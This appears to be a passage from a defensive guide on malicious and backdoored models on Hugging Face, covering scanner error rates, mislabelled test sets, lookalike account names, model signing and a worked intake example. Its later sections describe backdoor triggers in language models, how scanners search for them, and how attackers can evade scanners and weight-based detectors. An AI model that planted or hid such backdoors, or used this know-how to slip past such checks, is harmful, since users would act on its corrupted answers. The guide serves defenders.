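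Fickling caught most of the models on the hub, but missed nearly every malicious test file and flagged every harmless one. Ali and Case explain that it could not read PyTorch's archive files and crashed on some instructions. But *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), which used an older version of Fickling on almost the same files, reports that it missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged 96 harmless ones. An error rate for Fickling means little unless the reader knows which version was used and how it was run.

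At the time of the study, Hugging Face's own scanning had flagged six of the 41 models and some of the files in a seventh, but not the other 34. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 were still online, including the model that sent data to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged that model, and Ali and Case say they reported it.

Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. It scanned 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, about one in 2,100, compared with one in 2,600 in the spring. The difference is small enough to be chance. They count two of the 105 as real malware. One posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and opened command shells on the user's computer. The other posed as a Llama model, searched the user's past commands for passwords and opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face disabled access to the fake Llama model after Ali and Case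 reported it.

ModelShield also misses attacks. Ali and Case took 10,000 of the models, checked by hand everything that the static scanners flagged, and confirmed eight as malicious. ModelShield had caught five. Of the other three, two crashed the loading software before any hostile code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. Ali and Case say that none of these was a classification error, because ModelShield never observed a harmful sequence. That distinction is useful for improving the tool, but someone who relied on it would still have missed all three.

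Some of these limits come from testing a model by running it. ModelShield detects only what happens during the test, and it can't trigger hostile code that needs a software package that isn't installed. It also runs on Linux, so it would miss malware for Windows, such as the program that the fake Privacy Filter installed.

### Why most flags are wrong

A flag from a static scanner is weak evidence that a model is malicious. In the check on 10,000 models, the static scanners together flagged 565, but only eight of those (about 1.4%) were malicious.

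The scanners wrongly flagged 557 of the 9,992 harmless models, or 5.6%. Because there were 1,249 harmless models for every malicious one, even this small error rate produced far more false alarms than there were malicious models.

The general formula is:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of models that are malicious, $s$ is the share of malicious models that the scanner flags, and $f$ is the share of harmless models that it flags. In this sample $p$ is 0.0008 and $f$ is 0.0557. $s$ is 1, but only because Ali and Case found all eight malicious models by checking flagged models. If the sample also contained malicious models that no static scanner flagged, $s$ would be lower.

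A much better scanner would still raise mostly false alarms. *DITTO* describes a tool that traces a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to check whether they look like an attack. In its developers' tests, the tool caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on these 10,000 models, it would flag the eight malicious ones and about 70 harmless ones, so only about 10% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only eight of the 9,992 harmless models, or 0.08%.

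This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many malicious files. In PickleBall's set, a quarter of the files are labelled malicious, and 82% of ModelScan's flags were right. With the same error rates on the 10,000 models, ModelScan would flag about seven malicious models and 634 harmless ones, so only 1% of its flags would be right. It must have raised fewer false alarms than that, because all four scanners together raised only 557. The harmless files in the test set are probably harder to judge than the average upload.

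Combining scanners catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. Hugging Face does something like this. According to Digregorio and colleagues, its final label for a file is the most severe one any of its scanners gave.

Tools that observe a model's behaviour can do better. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports that one such tool, later known as ModelTracer, flagged 86 of 12,973 files, of which 14 were malicious. The other 72 had opened a network connection point on the user's own computer and closed it again, which is harmless. RE-MOAT, the tool in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, uses more precise rules about what a model may do at each stage. It flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and its developers confirmed all 23 by hand. They don't report checking the unflagged files, so the number of attacks it missed is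 unknown.

Most flags in the sample of 10,000 were wrong, but a flagged model was still about 18 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. A flag is therefore reason enough to examine the file, but not to tell other people that it contains malware.

### A test set with doubtful labels

Anyone who calculates an error rate first has to decide which files are really malicious. Ali and Case investigated the 37 "malicious" test files that ModelShield had missed, and found that many did nothing harmful:

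- One contained no payload at all.
- Sixteen only printed text.
- Four wrote harmless files to unimportant places.
- Three did something else harmless, such as opening a debugging tool.
- Four failed before they could do anything, because of errors in the code or missing files.
- Nine could have worked on another computer. Four were for Windows, and five needed extra software packages.

Once Ali and Case had installed the packages, ModelShield detected five of the 37 files it had missed. Only four of the remaining 32 clearly could have harmed someone.

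RE-MOAT's developers also checked the 84 files. They agreed that one had no payload, set aside three that worked only on Windows, and reclassified 21 others as harmless, 18 of which printed a message or did something equivalent. RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files (26%) under the original labels and none of 59 under the new ones. Relabeling alone cut ModelTracer's miss rate from 47.5% to 28.8%.

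Neither set of labels is clearly better. A file that prints a message when loaded proves that its author could run code on the user's computer, and a small change could make it delete files or steal passwords. A company that never wants model files to run code would want to block it. But the file doesn't harm anyone who loads it, so counting it as malware exaggerates the threat. Either definition can be useful, but error rates based on different definitions aren't comparable.

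Ali and Case are not entirely consistent. They excuse ModelShield for missing the four test files that wrote harmless files, but they include the model that creates an empty file among their 41. That model starts a separate program to create the file, which matches one of ModelShield's patterns, but the harm to the user is about the same.

DITTO's developers removed only the file with no payload and kept the demonstrations in the malicious group. When they replaced the language model in their tool with a smaller one, the tool missed 24 of 92 malicious files. The missed files were obvious demonstrations, such as files that print a message. The smaller model may simply have applied a narrower definition of "malicious".

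PickleBall's result also depends on the labels. The tool blocked all 84 files, and its developers say this prevented every malicious model from running its payload, but one of those files had no payload. According to Ali and Case, PickleBall blocked it because none of the tool's rules covered the software library the file used.

### JFrog's 96% claim

When JFrog announced its partnership with Hugging Face in March 2025, it said it had analysed all the models that Hugging Face marked as "unsafe" because of pickle scanning, and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. JFrog was promoting a competing scanner, so it had an obvious reason to make the others look bad.

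Independent figures suggest that the claim is roughly right. In the sample of 10,000 models, 98.6% of the flags were wrong. DITTO's developers examined all 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in a sample of popular repositories, and found nothing malicious. These groups aren't quite comparable, because Ali and Case combined four scanners and popular repositories are unlikely to contain unnoticed malware. But malicious models are so rare that it would be surprising if far fewer than 96% of the flags were wrong.

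The same announcement also claims that JFrog's scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives, and a press release from JFrog (2025) repeats this as "more than 96%". This claim is about how many of the wrong flags JFrog's scanner would avoid, while the earlier 96% is about how many existing flags are wrong.

Suppose Hugging Face flagged 1,000 models. If the first claim is true, about 960 of the flags are wrong and 40 are right. If the second is also true, JFrog's scanner would wrongly flag only about 38 of those 960 models. If it still caught the 40 malicious ones, about half of its flags would be right, compared with 4% of Hugging Face's. But JFrog published no data that would let anyone check this.

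There is little independent evidence, and it isn't encouraging. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two harmless Keras models, each with a Lambda layer that did nothing. JFrog's scanner marked both as "Unsafe", while Protect AI's marked them only as "Suspicious". JFrog had criticised other scanners in its announcement for flagging every model with a Lambda layer. Two files are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that JFrog's scanner could make the same mistake.

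The press release also reports 25 malicious models that no other scanner had identified, but not how many of them were demonstrations. One of the announcement's examples of a threat that other scanners had underrated is a model that opens the Windows calculator. JFrog says this model has "clear malicious intent", but it came from the MustEr account, so it may be another of JFrog's own tests.

JFrog is more careful in its documentation than in its marketing. *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked as dangerous on Hugging Face aren't malicious, and that some malicious models aren't marked.

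### Attacks that scanners miss

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get malicious files past scanners. Ali and Case tested 29 published variants. The best static scanner, ModelAudit, caught 19, and ModelScan caught nine. ModelShield caught all 29, but most of the test files contained a payload that Ali and Case chose because it was easy to observe. The test shows that disguising the file doesn't fool ModelShield, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could disguise the payload's behaviour. RE-MOAT's developers say their tool has no defence against attackers who try to hide from this kind of monitoring.

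Scanners also fail to read some files. ModelScan produced a result for only 79% of the 1,051 files in DITTO's test. Its published miss rate of 8.4% covers only the malicious files it scanned, so a user who assumes that files without a result are safe will miss a larger share.

Hugging Face has labelled unscanned files as safe. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two files that exploited flaws in Skops. None of the scanners on the hub supported the format, so they found nothing, and Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe" when "Not scanned" would have been accurate.

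A reassuring label can affect what people do. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with built-in scanners. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the share may be different among model users in general.

### How to judge a paper or a company's post

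Peer review can miss errors. PickleBall appeared at a major computer security conference, but its reviewers apparently didn't notice the problems with the test files. This is understandable, as reviewers rarely have time to run 84 supposedly malicious files. They also missed a contradiction about ModelScan, which has 16 false positives in the results table but none according to one sentence in the text. DITTO gives its main accuracy score as 0.966 in most places but 0.996 in one summary. Readers should take figures from the tables where they can, and check that the text agrees.

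**Released files** were more useful than peer review in this case. Three other teams could find the mislabelled file because PickleBall had published its test set. Ali and Case have also released ModelShield's code and details of every model they judged malicious, so readers can check how many look like demonstrations. The press release alone doesn't give enough detail to do this for JFrog's 25 models.

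Repeating a test independently can show which results are stable. PickleBall and a paper by Ali and Case both report that ModelScan missed nine of the malicious test files and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. Fickling's results, however, varied enormously between teams. ModelShield and RE-MOAT are so new that no outside team seems to have tested either yet.

A realistic threat model matters because an attack may work only under unusual conditions. RE-MOAT turned off the safety settings in PyTorch and Keras so that they wouldn't hide any threats. The 23 models it found do run hostile code, but some might do nothing under the normal settings. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting blocked all 84 malicious files in PickleBall's test, but it also blocked 95 of the 252 harmless ones, which gives people a reason to turn it off.

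**Download counts** are poor evidence of how many people an attack has harmed, even when they haven't been inflated, as the fake Privacy Filter's count probably was. The most downloaded of the 41 models had 192 downloads, well ahead of the real reverse shell, but few people would have downloaded it to use it, because its name describes it as a proof of concept for getting past a scanner. The fake MiniLM model had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, which suggests that automated tools made many of them.

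The incentive to sell scanners affects some of a security company's claims more than others. When a company names a file and shows what its code does, competitors can easily catch a mistake. HiddenLayer's analysis of the fake Privacy Filter is convincing for this reason, even though the company sells security products. Claims about how many threats exist, or how badly other scanners perform, are harder to check and more useful for marketing.

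Academics also want their own tools to look good. PickleBall, ModelShield, RE-MOAT and DITTO each score best in their developers' own paper, on the measure that the paper emphasises. Ali and Case stress that ModelShield had no false positives. But its F1 score, which counts both false positives and false negatives, was 72% on the test set, compared with 88% for PickleScan. The doubtful labels lowered ModelShield's score, but a reader who saw only the claim about false positives would not know that PickleScan had the higher F1.

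### Which evidence deserves the most trust

For a claim that a particular model is malicious or has a backdoor, a reasonable ranking from strongest to weakest is:

1. **Several teams examined the same file and agree about it.** They would all have to make the same mistake for the claim to be wrong.
2. **One team identifies the exact file, shows the evidence and makes the file available.** Other people can check the finding even if nobody has done so yet.
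3. **A report gives the file's hash and a detailed analysis, but not the file.** Most good company advisories belong here. They are usually more reliable about what the code does than about who wrote it or how many victims it had.
4. **A report names the model but not the version.** The finding may be correct, but a user can't be sure that it applies to the files they have.
5. **A scanner flags the model, and nobody has looked further.** The flag is probably wrong.

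A news story or catalogue entry is no stronger than its source, and is often weaker because its writer has left out the doubts.

The absence of any finding about a model is much harder to rank. Nearly every model that is on no list contains no hostile code, but mainly because hostile code is rare. At the rate Ali and Case found in the spring, about one new Hugging Face upload in 2,600 was malicious by their definition. PickleScan missed 18 of their 41 malicious models, so a clean PickleScan result would more than halve the risk, to about one in 5,800.

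These averages also apply only if the user picked the model at random. An attacker targeting a particular company can test a file against the public scanners before uploading it and keep changing it until none of them flags it, so a clean result is very weak evidence that such a file is safe.

There isn't even a reliable average for altered weights or weaknesses in the original model. File scanners don't check for these problems, and researchers have tested only a small fraction of public models for them. A model with no reported backdoor may have passed careful tests or may never have been tested, and the lists look the same in both cases.

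## Using published findings when a team takes in a model

A published finding helps a team only if the team knows exactly which files it has. A sensible intake procedure therefore starts with the model's identity and leaves loading the model until late:

1. Confirm who published the model. A lookalike account borrows the reputation of the real one, and a search under the wrong name returns somebody else's record.
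2. Choose one revision, write down its full commit identifier and record a SHA-256 hash for every file. All later checks then concern the same files, even if the publisher changes the repository that afternoon.
3. Take the weights in safetensors if the repository has them, and skip the pickle files. Not loading a pickle file is safer than scanning it.
4. Leave `trust_remote_code` off. If the model can't run without its own scripts, either choose another model or have a programmer read the scripts first.
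5. Search the published sources. This is cheap, and a confirmed finding may settle the matter before anyone loads a file.
6. Scan the files and load them for the first time on an isolated computer, with no internet connection, passwords or company data. Scanners miss some attacks, so this computer should contain nothing worth stealing.
7. Test the model's behaviour, next to the model it came from if possible. File scanners don't check for altered weights.
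8. Sign the approved files, store them internally and make the company's software load only that copy. Nobody outside can then change the files.
9. Repeat the searches every few months, and whenever the team changes the model or the software that loads it. Researchers may publish findings about a file long after its release.

The first five steps don't run anything from the repository, and most teams could finish them in an afternoon. Few projects seem to do this much, since Nguyen and colleagues found that the common ways programs load flagged models include no checks of origin or integrity.

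### Does the name lead to the right model?

An attacker can pick a name that people will mistake for a better-known one, which is called squatting. In 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded models and found 1,574 possible cases. About 10% of these, roughly 160, looked suspicious or harmful. They also found 302 lookalikes among 127,011 organisations and judged 4.8% of them (14 or 15) explicitly malicious. So deliberate impostors seem rare, but the model comparison covered only imitations of the most downloaded models and would not have detected a fake copy of a specialised model that only a few companies want.

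Checking for misspellings catches only some impostors. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI supply chain attacks on Hugging Face* describes an organisation called facebook-llama, whose repositories used several methods to run malicious code. The name has no misspelling and looks plausible because Meta owns Facebook and makes the Llama models. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) also notes that a small change to the name of an ordinary software package often indicates squatting, whereas such changes are normal in model names.

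*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) reports that Hugging Face verifies organisations that can show they control a particular web domain. This is useful as long as the team checks that the domain belongs to the organisation it has in mind. Following a link to the hub from the maker's own website is better. A polished page or a high download count is weak evidence that a model is genuine. The fake Privacy Filter had both. The ninth most downloaded model in the 2023 study was genuine and had 6.9 million downloads a month, but it had no model card.

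A correct name can also lead to the wrong model. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, did the work behind the ATLAS case study on attackers who take over the names of deleted accounts. It distinguishes two cases:

- The owner deletes the account and its models. Programs that request the model get an error (HTTP status 404), so their users notice that something is wrong.
- The owner transfers the model to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address (status 307), so everything keeps working and nobody has a reason to look.

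A team can check for the second case by requesting each model under the name in its code. If the hub redirects the request and the old account no longer exists, the team should change the name in the code immediately. Unit 42 found names that an attacker could take over in thousands of open-source projects, including in default settings, documentation and example notebooks. This is a count of exposed projects, and the takeovers Unit 42 describes in detail were its own tests. Google, whose model catalogue was one of the targets in those tests, now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

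Pinning a specific commit protects against both cases. Git computes a commit identifier from the files and their history, so an attacker can't easily attach the old identifier to different files. The download either fails or returns the original. Pinning a branch name such as `main` doesn't protect the team, because the attacker's repository can have a `main` branch too. Unit 42 also recommends keeping an internal copy for sensitive uses, but only after scanning and verifying the model, since the team may otherwise save a bad copy.

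### How to search, and what to write down

No source answers every question, so the team has to search by several things it knows about the model.

| Search by | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Security companies' posts, the hub's public threads, a web search for the exact account name | The account may have changed hands |
| Repository and revision | Insights DB, scan results on the hub, advisories, papers | The finding may concern another revision |
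| Base model | Papers, AVID, government evaluations, the base model's own card | The further-trained model may behave differently |
| File hash | VirusTotal, lists of hashes in advisories | A converted copy has a different hash |
| Loading library | CVE, OSV, GitLab's advisories | The finding depends on the installed version, whatever the model |

Searching by base model takes the most work. Hugging Face's metadata has a `base_model` tag, which Nguyen and colleagues used to trace the relatives of flagged models. A team can follow the same tags up to the parent and grandparent models and search for each by name. If the uploader left the tag out, the team may find a clue to the parent in the configuration file, though unrelated models can share a design.

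A search for published findings on a model can return results about a different copy of it. Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, an entry in a database of published attacks and defences, lists Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct under "Affected systems". The entry summarises a paper in which Microsoft's researchers planted backdoors in their own copies of that model. Someone who read only the list could conclude that the official release has a backdoor, which the paper does not claim. Promptfoo does state that nobody has independently verified the findings in its entry.

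The software that downloads or loads the model needs its own search, because a search for the model's name would miss entries such as OSV's *MAL-2024-10727* (2024). That entry covers huggingface-hubs, a Python package whose name differs by one letter from that of Hugging Face's own download library. Installing it sent the computer's name, a file path and the user's name to the package's author. OSV classes it as a probable security test with little potential for harm, but a similar package could do much more damage.

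If the searches find nothing, the team should record:

- the date and the exact terms it searched for, including the revision and hashes;
- each source it searched, and whether that source covers this kind of model at all;
- whether a scanner examined this revision and found nothing, or never examined it;
- which questions nobody seems to have investigated, such as whether the weights contain a backdoor.

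The note "Insights DB scanned this revision on 3 October and reported no threats; no backdoor test found" is much more useful than "no known issues". A colleague who reads it a year later can see which searches to repeat, and won't assume the model passed a backdoor test.

### What tests of the weights can find

The simplest test is to give the model the kind of work it will do, and compare its answers with those of the base model. This can reveal poor accuracy, refusals, bias and clumsy backdoors that ordinary text sets off. If a harmful behaviour appears in a share $r$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ tests all miss it is:

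$$(1-r)^n$$

The team needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 inputs. If the trigger is a secret phrase, nobody is likely to type it by accident, so the team needs a method that searches for triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a method, which Microsoft developed for open language models. They had noticed that backdoored models memorise the doctored training examples especially well, and can be made to repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

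1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It looks for strings that recur in those outputs, since the trigger may be among them.
3. It cuts the strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of ordinary questions and gives it a score.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

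The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over a set of ordinary questions $P$, and lower is more suspicious:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p)+\delta L_{ent}(x,p)+\zeta L_{div}(x,p)\right]$$

Each term measures an effect that triggers tend to have. $L_{attn}$ is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question. $L_{ent}$ is low when the model's output becomes unusually predictable. $L_{div}$ is low when the model becomes unlikely to give its usual answer. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set each term's weight.

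Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when given the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These are good results for a scanner that isn't given the trigger. It often doesn't need to recover the exact phrase, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Even if the real scanner's false alarm rate is much lower than that, most of its alarms on a public hub could be false, as with file scanners.

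The last step also depends on which kind of harm the tester is looking for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another, based on a code-checking program, for insecure code. A team worried about slanted summaries would have to design a third. Microsoft adds that the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and hasn't been tried on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

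An outside test found a further weakness. Haselhorst and colleagues collected 512 unprompted outputs from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor to see whether it would leak its training examples. Only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. They tested only the leak, with a single setting, rather than the whole scanner. The result still makes sense because their trigger is an obsessive tone that users can express in many ways, so the model has no fixed string to repeat.

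Other triggers are even less like a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when somebody trains the model further, and others that need several short strings spread over a conversation. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the searcher already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

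A team can sometimes find a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. A token is suspicious if it scores far higher than it does in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. On two small models, with about 350 million parameters each, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when the attacker trained the model to keep this score low, the method found none of the triggers, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

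Khilar also summarises mathematical proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone can construct a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will detect. So no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor. The proofs assume an attacker who builds the weights to hide a backdoor, and backdoors from poisoned training data may be easier to find.

A clean result means that one method found no trigger of the kinds it can recognise in one revision of the model. It doesn't rule out other backdoors, and it gives no information about hostile code in the files or weaknesses in the original model. The team should record the method and its settings with the result.

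### Signatures and bills of materials

Signing a model can prove where it came from but not whether it is safe. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for model signatures. The signing program lists all the model's files with a hash of each, then signs the list with a private key. The recipient recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key. If both checks succeed, whoever holds the private key signed exactly these files.

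The project's developers recommend a service called Sigstore, which spares publishers from looking after a long-term key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves their identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature goes into a permanent log, so a company can notice if a dishonest employee signs a model in its name. The person who checks the signature has to specify whose identity they expect, because an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious model using their own identity.

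NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue. Its *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the checking tool. The certificate comes from the same catalogue as the model, so a cautious team would keep a certificate from an earlier visit and compare it with the new one. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle that signs models automatically when people upload them. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to manually set up their servers to check signatures when downloading a model.

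A signature covers only the files on its list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, which can also change what the model does. In the ATLAS case where researchers altered only the chat template, the model would pass a check of the weights alone. The team should therefore sign the whole folder.

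Many people run quantised models, whose weights take up less space because each number is less precise. Someone other than the model's maker often does the quantising, and the maker's signature doesn't cover the new file. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that if the quantiser signs the file, the signature proves only who produced it, and a dishonest quantiser could also sign a backdoored version.

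A team can check a quantised model against its original weights by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of models in the GGUF format, and none recorded everything needed to do this. The format has no field for the computer environment that produced the file. Even so, for four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details and recreated seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC hardware. A team can avoid the problem by doing its own quantisation from weights it has already checked. It should also test the quantised version, because an attacker may have designed the original weights to misbehave only after quantisation.

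The team's internal copy needs a signature that other departments can check but not forge. Some tools use one shared secret for both signing and checking. *Modelstamp* (2026) explains that anyone with such a secret can sign a replacement file, and that somebody can present an old signed file as current. Public-key signatures solve the first problem. For the second, the team needs a list of the versions it currently approves, because the signature on a withdrawn model remains valid.

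An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model or product, such as the base model, training data and software. CycloneDX and SPDX are two common formats. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif notes that both formats record where a model came from but provide no cryptographic way to check it. A supplier's bill is therefore only a claim, and an uploader can leave out the real parent model by mistake or on purpose. Maruseac and colleagues hope to include such details in signed records, which would prove who made a claim. That proof is useful if the claim turns out to be false.

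A bill of materials that the team writes for itself is more reliable. It should list the model's revision and hashes, its declared parent models, the loading software and every product that uses the model. If a paper later reports a backdoor in a parent model, the team can search its bills and find the affected products within minutes.

### What to do with each kind of finding

| Finding | Decision | Conditions |
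|---|---|---|
| No finding, known publisher, satisfactory tests | Accept | Record what nobody has tested, and set a date for the next search |
| A pickle file with a flag that an analyst has explained as harmless | Convert | Convert to safetensors on an isolated computer, then test the new file |
| A pickle file with code that nobody can explain | Reject | Keep the hash, so that nobody downloads the file again |
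| Confirmed hostile code | Reject | If anyone has loaded the file, treat that computer as compromised |
| A model that needs its own scripts | Isolate or replace | Run only a version of the scripts that a programmer has read |
| A backdoor in a file with the same hash | Reject | Look for a clean original |
| A backdoor in another revision or a parent model | Isolate, then usually replace | Test the known trigger before deciding |
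| A weakness in the original model that matters for this use | Replace | Accept only if added protection works in the team's own tests |
| A weakness that doesn't matter for this use | Accept | Check again if the use changes |
| A flaw in the loading library | Accept | Upgrade the library first |
| A name that now belongs to someone else | Reject | Look for the original at its new address |

Isolating a model means running it without access to the internet, passwords or other programs. This limits what hostile code can do. It does little to prevent harm from a backdoor that changes the model's answers, because that harm happens when people believe the answers.

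### A worked example

In this invented example, a housing charity receives hundreds of letters a week from tenants and wants a model to summarise them and mark the urgent ones. A staff member finds a 7-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face that someone has fine-tuned for this task. Nobody at the charity has heard of the uploader.

The account is eight months old, has two models and doesn't claim to represent any organisation, so the team record the publisher as unknown. They also note the commit identifier of the latest revision (revision B here) and the hash of each file. The weights are available only as a pickle file. The model needs no scripts of its own, so `trust_remote_code` stays off.

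The searches produce four results:

- The hash has no match on VirusTotal.
- One scanner flags the pickle file in revision B, and three others don't.
- A paper reports a backdoor in an earlier revision (revision A). A certain phrase makes the model mark any letter as not urgent.
- The charity's version of the loading library has a known flaw, which a newer version fixes.

The team upgrades the library and then investigates the scanner's flag. An analyst lists the pickle file's imports without loading the file. All but one are normal for model weights. The exception is a class that a well-known training program uses to store settings such as the learning rate. The scanner flagged the file because this class isn't on its list of safe imports.

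The analyst then loads the file on a disposable virtual machine without a network connection, records what it does and saves the weights as safetensors. Nothing unexpected happens, and the new file gives the same answers as the old one. The imports are checked before loading because hostile code in a pickle file could change the weights while they load, and the conversion would then save the altered version. If any import had remained unexplained, the right decision would have been to reject the file.

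The paper is harder to deal with. It gives a hash for the weights in revision A, which doesn't match the hash of the weights in revision B. If the hashes had matched, the team could have rejected the model at once. The uploader described revision B as "retrained on more letters" but didn't say whether the retraining started from revision A or from the original base model. If it started from revision A, the backdoor may have survived.

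The team loads revision A in the same isolated environment. The paper includes the phrase, so the team writes 200 letters about urgent problems, such as gas leaks, and gives each one to three models, with and without the phrase. The table shows how many letters each model wrongly marks as not urgent.

| Model | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
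| Revision A | 8 of 200 | 191 of 200 |
| Revision B | 7 of 200 | 9 of 200 |

The result for revision A confirms the paper's finding and shows that the test can detect the backdoor. In revision B, the phrase makes no clear difference, and Microsoft's method finds no trigger. The team gives the Microsoft result little weight because the method missed two of the twelve 8-billion-parameter Llama models with fixed responses in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, and a wrong urgency label is subtler than a fixed response.

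The team has to decide whether to trust revision B, when a missed gas leak could kill someone. The backdoor in revision A may have been planted by the uploader or by somebody who slipped doctored letters into the training data. The same person could have planted a new trigger phrase in revision B, and the team has no reliable way to find it.

Rejecting revision B would mean losing accuracy, since it makes about half as many mistakes as the base model on ordinary letters. But the charity has thousands of old letters that its staff have marked as urgent or not, so it decides to fine-tune the base model itself and replace revision B. It downloads the base model in safetensors from the maker's verified account, goes through the same procedure, trains the model on its own letters and repeats the test. It then signs and stores the new model, and writes a bill of materials that names the base model's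 revision.

If the charity had only wanted to sort letters by topic for a monthly report, running revision B in isolation would have been reasonable, because a wrong answer would have done little harm.

The team also keeps its notes on revision B so that another department doesn't have to start again: "We found an explanation for the pickle flag. The known trigger had no clear effect in 200 letters, but we haven't ruled out other triggers. We replaced this revision because errors could endanger tenants and the base model was available." The team sends its results to the paper's authors, who had tested only revision A, and schedules a repeat of the searches on the base model in six months.
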